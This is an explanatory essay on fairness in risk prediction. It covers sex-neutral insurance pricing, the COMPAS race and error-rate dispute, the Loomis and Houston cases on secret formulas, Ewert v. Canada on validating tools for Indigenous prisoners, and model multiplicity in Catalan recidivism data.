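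Men could be paying more simply because they drive more powerful cars. Or insurers could be charging extra for powerful cars because men drive them. Both can be true at once, and a simplified pricing formula shows how:

price = a + b × engine power + c × (1 if the driver is male, 0 if female)

If an insurer deletes the last term and refits the formula, the weight on engine power changes from b to b + c × d, where d is how much the chance that a driver is male rises with each extra kilowatt. Even if no one at the insurer intends it, a woman with a powerful car then pays part of the old surcharge on men, and a man with a low-powered car avoids part of it.

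Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated the size of the effect using about 36,000 liability policies that one German insurer had sold for 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than otherwise similar women, and their cars averaged 78 kilowatts, compared with 59 for the women's cars. Between the ages of 26 and 65, sex made almost no difference to the premium.

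The researchers refitted the insurer's prices without sex, as they expected insurers to do. They then calculated benchmark prices free of proxy effects, using a method from the economists Pope and Sydnor. The method includes sex when estimating the other weights, so that engine power keeps its own weight b, and then adds the same average amount for sex to everyone's price. The two sets of prices were nearly identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for the young and the old, and most of all for young women.

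Deleting sex also barely worsened the fit, lowering the correlation with the insurer's actual prices from 0.838 to 0.836. Aseervatham and colleagues take this partly as evidence that other variables were acting as proxies for sex, but the fit would also barely change if sex hardly mattered for most drivers, as their own data show. They had only prices from before the ban, so they could estimate what the simple method would produce but not what insurers went on to charge.

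Occupation is another obvious possible proxy for sex, but insurers were already using it before the ban. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots received lower quotes than nurses. So a nurse's premium today can't show that an insurer has found a substitute for sex. A change in the weight insurers gave to occupation after December 2012 would be better evidence.

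The European Commission's guidelines permit factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. Engine power clearly qualifies, but the guidelines set no numerical test for how much weight it may be given. Insurers have a reason to prefer simply deleting sex from the model, because the resulting model predicts claims better than the benchmark.

The benchmark also requires an insurer to know each customer's sex in order to remove its influence. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a similar averaging method for protected traits in general, proposed by Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich. But many British motor insurers have deleted sex from their data altogether, according to the technical blog Burning Cost (2026). The blog cites a 2025 paper by Zhang, Liu and Shi on making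 the correction without it.

### Is it wrong to judge people by a true average?

Norris's lawyer told the Supreme Court, "We must treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics." Taken literally, this would end insurance. An insurer who charges a driver more after two crashes is also judging that driver by a group, people who have had two crashes, many of whom will not crash this year. A model with a hundred inputs still judges drivers by group, but the groups are smaller.

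Stevens did not take the idea of treating people as individuals literally. His example was a job that requires height, where an employer may not reject a tall woman because women are shorter on average. The example is persuasive because the employer could measure her. Burger replied that no one can know how long a woman will live, so charging her by the average treats women "as individually as it is possible to do".

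Burger's argument seems right about the height example, since generalising is much harder to defend when a better fact is easy to get. But it goes too far as a defence of the department, which could have asked who smoked. The argument also applies equally well to race, which predicted lifespan too and is no easier to replace with a measurement of the individual's remaining years. Burger set race aside because a statutory exception covered only sex, but that reason rests on what Congress had enacted, not on statistics.

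Car insurers can come closer to measuring each driver's risk directly. After the ban, the British company Drive Like a Girl began to insure drivers of either sex who agreed to have a black box record their driving. Predicting crashes from harsh braking is still a generalisation, but drivers can change how they brake.

A single price for both sexes does make lower-risk people pay for others, but so did pricing by sex. A careful man of 19 who paid £2,976 for insurance in 2011 was already subsidising reckless men of the same age. A single price would have reduced his overpayment and increased that of a careful young woman. Nobody knows each person's true risk, so every set of prices contains subsidies, and anyone who objects to a particular subsidy needs some further reason.

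The rest of the objection is practical. A higher price discourages risky people from driving, and people who think they are overcharged may leave. Leaving was hardly a problem in Los Angeles, because few people quit a job over a slightly worse pension, and the department could not point to any workers who had. It was a problem in German health insurance, where some people can choose between public and private cover. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* (2020) found that the ban raised women's chance of switching from public to private insurance relative to men's. Women have higher health costs on average, so the private insurers' customers became more expensive to cover and the public system's became cheaper. Ignoring an accurate predictor is therefore a bigger problem where customers can choose their insurer.

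If generalising is not wrong in itself, the case against using sex has to rest on something particular to sex. Stevens argued that sorting workers by sex preserves traditional assumptions about them, and women had long lost jobs and pay because of such assumptions. This argument supports *Manhart* well but the Oklahoma decision less well, because, as Justice Rehnquist said in dissent, young men had no comparable history of discrimination. For car insurance, this history counts against the ban, because the ban raised prices for young women. The best defence of the ban, and a reasonable one, is that a rule against all sex-based prices is easier to keep than one that requires judges to decide, price by price, which sex deserves protection.

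### Why age is different

In the Oklahoma case, the Court said the state could set any minimum age for buying beer, provided that it was the same for both sexes. Oklahoma could therefore have raised the limit for women to 21, although the police had arrested only 0.18% of them and the roadside survey had found that drivers under 20 were generally less involved with alcohol than drivers as a whole. Accuracy can't explain why that rule would have been lawful when the existing one was not.

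An insurer would lose much more information by ignoring age than by ignoring sex. In the German data, men aged 26 to 30 paid €258 less than similar men aged 17 to 20, which is twice the largest clear gap between the sexes among young adults.

The law also treats sex and age differently, but less sharply than insurers' practice suggests. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of both sex and age, as Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL* sets out. Article 23 adds a separate guarantee of equality between women and men. The Belgian case succeeded on the argument that the 2004 directive contradicted its own purpose, but a young driver could not use that argument because the directive covers only sex. The public does not see age as obviously fairer either. In a survey across five European countries that Aseervatham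 and colleagues cite, people found sex and age the least acceptable of all the factors that insurers use.

The strongest moral argument for treating age and sex differently is that people change age. A man who pays a high premium at 19 will pay a lower one at 40, so over a lifetime most people pay both the higher and the lower price. Someone who pays more because of sex may go on paying more for life. This argument works for a policy that people renew every year, but not for a decision to jail someone at 19. Criminal risk scores often count age, and sometimes sex, against the defendant.

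## COMPAS: unequal error rates and a secret formula

The best-known risk assessment tool in American criminal justice is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which became part of Equivant in 2017, developed it in the 1990s to help prison and probation staff decide how closely to supervise offenders and what treatment to offer them. Judges later began to receive the scores when setting bail and sentencing. Two disputes followed, one over whether the scores were unfair to Black defendants and the other over whether a court may use a formula that the defendant can't inspect.

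### What COMPAS predicts, and how well

COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, which staff take partly from criminal records and partly from an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions is about race.

The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several outcomes, including any new crime and a new violent crime. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% risk. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company kept the weight of each answer secret.

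For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters at the investigative news organisation obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court and jail records for the next two years and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest. By their counts COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 people, or 65%. (The 61% in ProPublica's summary is the tool's precision, meaning the share of flagged people whom the police did arrest again.)

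Predicting no new arrest for anybody would have been right for about 55% of those people. Even that comparison makes COMPAS look better than it is, because ProPublica's file contains too many people who were arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts their share at 45.1% in the file and 36.2% after a correction, which hardly changes the tool's accuracy. At the corrected rate, predicting no arrest for anybody is right about 64% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS.

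COMPAS still predicts reoffending better than chance. Its ten-point score ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 66% of the time, on a measure closely related to AUC. Northpointe's own study found 68%. Both figures are below the 70% that the company described as typically satisfactory.

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 ordinary people recruited online. Each volunteer read 50 short descriptions of defendants from the Broward file, giving sex, age, current charge and the numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The volunteers were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 questions.

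Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but argued that its design had helped the volunteers. Each volunteer saw only a handful of highly predictive facts and learned after every answer whether it was right. A judge reads long, inconsistent files and may never hear what happened to the defendant. About half of the people in the descriptions had a new arrest, so volunteers who overestimated risk lost little accuracy.

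When Lin and colleagues changed these conditions, the volunteers did much worse. Asked to predict violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of the group, volunteers without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. Predicting no violence from anybody would also have been right 89% of the time, so a test of ranking is more convincing. For this, they gave people fuller descriptions of offenders from a southwestern state, 9% of whom later went back to prison. The half whom the volunteers considered riskiest included 58% of those who went back, barely better than chance, while the half whom the state's own tool ranked as riskiest included 74%.

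These volunteers were not judges, and no defendant's liberty depended on their answers. Later trials with the Public Safety Assessment tested the separate question of whether judges decide better when they see a score.

The Broward figures are more than a decade old. Other tools in use besides COMPAS include the Public Safety Assessment, the Level of Service Inventory (a commercial questionnaire) and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that most state governments buy their tools from private companies. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) expected machine learning to soon make fixed formulas like COMPAS obsolete. That has not happened in the courts, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced system in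 2026.

### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based on a comparison of the tool's errors by race. Readers can check this comparison using the counts ProPublica published.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
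| Not arrested again, but scored 5 or more (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but scored 4 or less (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Scored 5 or more and arrested again (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The first gap was wider when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of arrest. The false positive rate for Black defendants was then three times the rate for white defendants.

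Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same risk for both races. The company argued that if Black and white defendants with a score of 8 are rearrested at the same rate, the tool is equally reliable for both when a court uses it.

ProPublica's counts largely support this. Precision is similar for the two groups, and Black defendants with a score of 5 or more were arrested again slightly more often than white defendants with such scores, which goes against the charge of bias. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. If the scores misstated either group's risk of arrest relative to the other's, they understated the risk for Black defendants. The error in ProPublica's file inflates the base rates and precision but barely changes the other two measures, so neither side's case depends on it.

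### Why both sides could be right

The four percentages in the table are mathematically related. Suppose a group has N people, a share p of whom are arrested again (the base rate), and the tool misses a share m of them. The tool then correctly flags (1 − m) × p × N people.

If its precision is v, these correct flags make up a share v of all flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false ones. The number of false flags is therefore

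(1 − m) × p × N × (1 − v)/v

The false positive rate is this number divided by the people who were not arrested again, of whom there are (1 − p) × N. N cancels, which leaves the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)

In a hypothetical example, a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in each of two groups of 3,000 people. The base rate in the first group is 50%, so 1,500 people are arrested again, and the tool flags 975 of them. At 60% precision, it also wrongly flags 650 of the 1,500 people who are not arrested again, a false positive rate of 43%.

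In the second group the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 780 of the 1,200 people who are arrested again and wrongly flags 520 of the other 1,800, a false positive rate of 29%. A score means the same thing in both groups and the tool misses the same share of each, yet someone who is not arrested again is 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group than in the second.

There are two exceptions. If the base rates were equal, all the other figures could be equal too. If the tool never flagged anyone wrongly, (1 − v)/v would be zero, and so would the false positive rate in both groups. Zehlike and colleagues set out a related theorem about the scores themselves, without a cut-off. If scores are calibrated within each group, their averages can't be equal across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

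So Northpointe could not have equalised every measure in Broward County, but this does not mean the gap had to be as wide as it was or take this form. In the example, the tool could have a false positive rate of 29% in both groups and keep its precision at 60%. It would then miss 57% of those arrested again in the first group and 35% in the second, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

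### Choosing a measure

An evaluator can calculate all of these measures from the same data, but the data don't determine which one matters most, because different people need to know different things. A judge reading a report wants to know how likely a person with this score is to reoffend, which precision or calibration measures. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being falsely flagged.

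Each measure can also mislead. Suppose Broward's police began to book 1,000 more Black people a year for trivial matters, all at very low risk of reoffending. COMPAS would rate them low, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%. The 805 people the tool had wrongly flagged would be no better off, and 1,000 more people would have been jailed.

Calibration has the opposite weakness. A formula that scored defendants by race alone, giving every Black defendant 51% and every white defendant 39%, would be perfectly calibrated for both groups in ProPublica's file.

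The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns what the judge does. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to misses. In Broward County, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two misses among Black defendants, but only three for every four misses among white defendants. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The difference could mean that the county considered it less serious to wrongly flag a Black person than a white person, but using the same cut-off for everybody will usually produce different ratios when base rates differ, even if nobody values the errors differently.

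Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that much of this debate is misdirected. All prediction projects the past into the future, so if the police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate forecast of arrests will give Black people higher scores. Removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting the outputs, makes the forecast less accurate without changing the conditions it reflects. Returning to judges' intuition doesn't help either, because judges also learn from the past, but less precisely and less visibly.

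Mayson focuses on what the tool predicts, which in most cases is arrest, a poor proxy for crime. Mayson argues that if no fair record of serious crime exists, the state has no basis for predicting it and should not detain people because of predicted arrests. This objection applies to both ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS and Northpointe's defence, since both used arrests to measure reoffending. Where the data are sound, Mayson thinks officials should still respond to high risk with support, such as services, more often than with restraint. COMPAS was originally built for roughly that purpose.

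Huq also rejects false positive rates as the test, and would ask whether using a tool places a net burden on a racial minority over the long run. That is closer to what people care about, but nobody could calculate it from a dataset like ProPublica's, because it depends on how detention affects families and neighbourhoods and on how much crime it prevents.

### What the US Constitution requires

Mayson writes that the law "provides no useful guidance" on which measure of equality to put first. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the constitutional rules mostly concern the grounds on which a government treats people differently. Courts apply strict scrutiny to distinctions by race, which the government can justify only with a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. They apply a looser test to distinctions by sex, which Oklahoma's beer law failed, and require only a rational connection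 to a legitimate interest for distinctions by age.

COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, so it doesn't trigger strict scrutiny on its face. The gap in false positive rates doesn't trigger it either, because the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law isn't unconstitutional simply because it affects one race more. A defendant would have to show something more, usually discriminatory intent. Huq thinks this doctrine fits algorithms poorly. Lawyers face a similar difficulty under *Batson* when a neutral-looking ranking removes mostly Black jurors.

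Some states have their own rules. California requires information on the accuracy of its pretrial tools by race, sex and type of offence. Such figures show the size of each gap but not which one matters.

The sources agree that tools should leave out race, but Nguyen and colleagues found no such agreement on sex and age. Regulations in Pennsylvania and California allow both. New Jersey forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by sex, but Wisconsin's highest court allowed a risk score that took sex into account in the case of Eric Loomis.

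### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that officials prepared for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning against using such scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

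The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence.

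Loomis first objected that the formula was secret. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and courts had found violations of that right where a judge used a report the defence could not see. Loomis said he could not test his score without knowing how the company weighed his answers. The justices replied that he had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes in them.

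This reply covers only half of the problem, because a defendant can check that the number of arrests is right but not whether the formula gives 12 arrests a sensible weight. The justices could not find out either. They asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the refusal was a mistake, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get."

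The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the scores satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found it reliable, although the violence score fell short of the usual standard. Abrahamson cited research in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders. The majority wrote that they were in no position to judge the science.

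Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. His expert compared COMPAS to how insurers sort drivers, and the justices accepted that it identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's own prison department warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. The justices concluded that a sentence based only on the score might violate due process, but that a judge who weighs the score with other facts knows more about the individual. That seems right within limits, since judges already generalise from previous convictions, much as insurers do from crashes.

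Loomis's third complaint was about the use of sex. He cited the Supreme Court's ruling on Oklahoma's beer law, which held that a generalisation about men can be true and still be an unconstitutional reason to treat a man differently. That ruling rested on equal protection, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the justices in his case didn't apply it. They held that using sex "promotes accuracy" and therefore benefits defendants too.

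The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis contended that it counted sex as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed everyone the same way, then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Counting maleness as a risk factor would raise a man's score, while ranking him only against men, who reoffend more on average, should lower it. The justices approved the use of sex on grounds of accuracy without determining which method COMPAS used.

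Their general point about accuracy has some support. In Broward County, 47.5% of women labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who read the label the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

### The limits and the warnings

The justices attached conditions to the score. Judges may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. (EU law draws a somewhat similar line around decisions based solely on automated processing.)

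These uses are hard to keep apart. A judge who thinks that an offender can't safely live in the community has usually decided on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule in a separate opinion by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The sentencing judge later said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the score, and the justices accepted this, although no defendant could disprove such a statement.

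The justices also required every report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning on five points:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
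- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The list is accurate, and the justices expected courts to update it as research came in. But a judge can do little with it, because the third point omits both the size of the racial gap and the measure that shows one. A judge who takes that point seriously might lower a Black defendant's score, although ProPublica's counts suggest that Black defendants were arrested at least as often as white defendants with the same score. Abrahamson also wanted to require judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case.

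Research on people who work with predictive models also gives reason for doubt. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) review studies in which people often followed a model's recommendation even when it was wrong, and struggled to interpret information about its uncertainty. They still prefer a warning to hiding the prediction, mainly on legal grounds under British law, but are unsure whether warnings improve decisions. Their warning would appear only beside uncertain predictions, whereas Wisconsin's appears on every report, so a judge can't use it to decide which scores to trust less.

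### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept a secret formula in 2017. From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district had judged teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a method called EVAAS, which it treated as a trade secret. Neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated a score or check the result, according to Education Week (2017). The district could dismiss teachers based on their evaluations, and it had announced a goal of firing 85% of those it rated ineffective, as Courthouse News reported.

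The teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed their due process claim to go to trial because a teacher had no way of knowing whether an error had lowered a score. He did not rule that the scores were wrong or that the district had broken the law.

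The teachers had two advantages over Loomis. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal can demand the evidence in enough detail to show that the decision is mistaken, whereas the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. The Houston scores also made up a significant part of each evaluation, while the Wisconsin judge said that COMPAS had not changed the sentence. Both differences are real, but it is odd that teachers who might lose their jobs had a stronger claim to check the calculation than a man who was going to prison.

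The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards.

Courts can also let one side's expert examine a formula without making it public. Nguyen and colleagues report that in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in New York let an expert for the plaintiffs examine the data behind COMPAS under strict confidentiality. The plaintiffs alleged that the tool punished people who had offended as juveniles for having been young, and they could not have tested that claim without the data.

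## Ewert v. Canada: accuracy as a legal duty

Wisconsin's justices let sentencing judges consider COMPAS scores although nobody had finished testing the tool on the state's offenders. Two years later, a Canadian prisoner won a case over a similar gap in testing, because Canadian law requires the prison service to keep its information about prisoners accurate.

The Correctional Service of Canada runs the prisons for people serving two years or more. Its staff set each prisoner's security level, grant or refuse escorted trips outside, and decide whether to recommend parole. Jeffrey Ewert objected to five of the tools they used:

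- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised rates a person on 20 traits and behaviours. Its developer meant it to identify psychopathy, but prison staff also use it to judge the risk of reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the risk of a new violent crime.
- The Static-99 estimates the long-term risk of sexual and violent reoffending among men convicted of a sexual offence.
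- A version of the Violence Risk Scale for sex offenders estimates the risk of sexual reoffending, and staff use it when planning treatment.

Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In his account, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, he recalls reading, in the manual for another of the service's risk tools, a warning not to use it on Aboriginal offenders. In April 2000 he complained that the others were unsuitable for the same reason, since their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

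The prison service rejected Ewert's complaints, then told him it was reviewing its tools. In 2003 one of its employees wrote in an internal email that Ewert would probably win, "And rightly so!", because such tools inflated the risk ratings of Indigenous prisoners. Judges ruled against him in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was still under way. According to Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, nothing suggests that the service ever finished the review.

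Ewert scored in the 100th percentile on the half of the psychopathy checklist about personality, such as superficial charm, and in the 51st on the half about behaviour, such as juvenile delinquency. He cites a 2013 study by Olver, Neumann, Wong and Hare in which the behaviour half predicted reoffending and the personality half did not, and he argues that his real risk is therefore average. But the study found the same pattern among non-Indigenous prisoners, so it counts against using the personality half to predict anyone's risk and is not evidence of cultural bias.

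### What the judges decided

At the trial in 2015, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work differently on Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The judge found that the scores had been one factor in decisions on Ewert's security level, parole recommendations and escorted trips, and barred the service from using them on him for the time being. Ewert had waived every parole hearing, so the scores' effect on his release is hard to judge. An appeal court reversed the ruling because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

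In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges ruled for Ewert under the prison statute. Section 24(1) requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information on offenders "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible".

The government argued that this rule only required staff to record the scores correctly. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that the section covers "any information", and that a finding that someone is likely to commit another violent crime is information about that person in the ordinary sense. Parliament had listed particular kinds of information in neighbouring sections when it wanted a narrower rule.

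The government also said that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only more or less predictive. Wagner answered that the duty could then be understood as one to rely on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. The government had defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's judgment, which Wagner thought was all the more reason to check them.

Ewert had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice meant showing some reason to doubt the tools, not proving them wrong. The service had known of the doubts since 2000. It had studied other tools for cultural bias and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, and research on these five would have been difficult but feasible. The statute also requires the service to respond to the needs of Indigenous people, whom it already held at higher security levels and for a larger share of their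 sentences than other prisoners. Wagner warned that a tool that overestimated their risk could widen those gaps, while one that underestimated it would endanger the public.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he lacked evidence that his statutory claim had not required. To show that the service had deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. To show unequal treatment, he had to prove that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. Hart's evidence was too uncertain to prove either point. This result is uncomfortable because the service had failed to do the research that might have settled the question.

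Justice Rowe, dissenting with Justice Côté, would have limited section 24(1) to facts such as age, criminal record and behaviour in prison. On this reading, the service would break the law if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but not if the test itself were poor. Prisoners could challenge a poor test by asking a court to review a particular decision.

Rowe also asked how well a tool must predict to count as accurate, and for whom. He asked whether the service would have to test its tools separately on Métis and other Indigenous prisoners, on men and women, and on people who live on reserves and people who don't. The majority didn't answer. These questions are hard because each division leaves fewer people to test, but the service still has to start testing.

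### What the judgment left open

The Court granted only a declaration that the service had broken section 24(1). It did not restore the trial judge's ban or overturn any decision about Ewert. The judges said that if the service wished to keep the tools, it must at least research whether and how far they work differently on Indigenous people. Ewert describes the ruling as an order to stop using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until the service validates them, but the Court issued no such order. He says lawyers have told him that the service still uses the tools on some of their clients.

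The judges did not find the tools inaccurate. They said that any further duty would depend on the test results, and that the service might have to modify or drop the tools. They did not hold that the service may always use a tool that passes its tests. Even a validated score could contribute to an unlawful decision. Rowe, who read the duty more narrowly, accepted that refusing to move a prisoner to lower security might be unreasonable if staff ignored the special circumstances of Indigenous offenders.

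A day after the ruling, the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the indefinite sentence of Wolfleg, the next prisoner to rely on Ewert's arguments. The court did so because the psychologists who assessed him had also relied on his history of violence, his failures under supervision and other clinical signs.

### Validation after Ewert

In its 2018–19 report, the prison ombuds told the service to hire independent experts to test every tool it used on Indigenous prisoners, according to Indigenous Watchdog. Six years after the judgment, the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) found that the gaps persisted and some had widened. Indigenous people made up a third of federal prisoners.

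The Correctional Service of Canada validated the Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case. The scale has 12 items and recommends a security level when a prisoner arrives. The service's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the scale has predictive validity for Indigenous men and for Indigenous women, but gives no figures. The service's researchers did the validation under a panel of outside academics. The Government of British Columbia has also reported that a risk tool the province uses predicts reoffending well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous people.

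Such results are reassuring only about ranking errors. A tool can rank Indigenous prisoners correctly and still overstate the risk of every one of them, which was Ewert's complaint. Testing for overstatement requires comparing the outcomes of Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners who have the same score.

This may explain how the service could find its scale valid after journalists had found it biased. A Globe and Mail investigation, also reported by Indigenous Watchdog, concluded that the scale and other tools gave racialised and female prisoners harsher ratings than they would otherwise have received.

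A proposed class action challenges the scale, some of whose 12 items cover work history, education, family life and housing. The plaintiffs argue that colonisation makes Indigenous people score badly on these items. Since 2019 the statute has required the service to consider such background in decisions about Indigenous prisoners, but when assessing risk the service may consider it only where it could lower the risk. The plaintiffs say that the scale uses this background to raise prisoners' assessed risk.

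The government doesn't dispute that Indigenous women, as a group, receive higher security ratings than other women. But a higher average rating alone doesn't prove the scale is wrong, and no court has yet decided whether it is. A Federal Court judge refused to let the class action proceed in 2023, partly because wardens set security levels case by case and may depart from the scale. Aileen Michel, the lead plaintiff, had sometimes received a lower level than her score suggested.

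The Federal Court of Appeal (2025) agreed that the equality claim was pleaded in too little detail, but gave Michel one chance to rewrite it and reapply. Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* that, in the judges' reasoning, a practice can discriminate against a group without harming every member in the same way. Michel's lawyer, who also represented Ewert, estimated that the class includes about 1,000 women.

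### One prisoner and 78 models

Even when a tool is well validated for a group, its use on each person in that group can be questioned. Ewert objects that if 75 of every 100 people rated high-risk will reoffend violently, detaining all 100 means detaining 25 who won't. He calls this the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. Giving each person a 75% risk score needn't involve that error, since a calibrated score already allows for the 25 who won't reoffend. Whether a 75% risk is high enough to justify detention depends on where the threshold should be set.

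A more awkward problem is that the 75% describes the group in which one formula placed the prisoner. Another formula, just as accurate overall, might have placed the same prisoner in a lower-risk group. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens in data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and sentence conditions.

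RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as level of education. Singh and Castillo obtained records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. With researchers at Catalonia's justice department, they wrote a program to identify everyone who went back to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. They built their models on the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned.

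Each of their models adds up points for the 43 facts, using whole-number weights. The researchers required that no sign of progress could raise a person's score. They first looked for the most accurate model. They then looked for others whose error rate on the earlier data was within one percentage point of that model's and whose errors fell more evenly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They repeated the search from ten starting points and found 78 models.

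The models in this study mostly made the same predictions, even though their weights varied considerably. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models also mostly made the same mistakes. Each model gets roughly 35% of people wrong, and if the mistakes of all 78 had been spread as evenly as possible across the test group, two models picked at random would have disagreed about some 46% of people rather than 9%.

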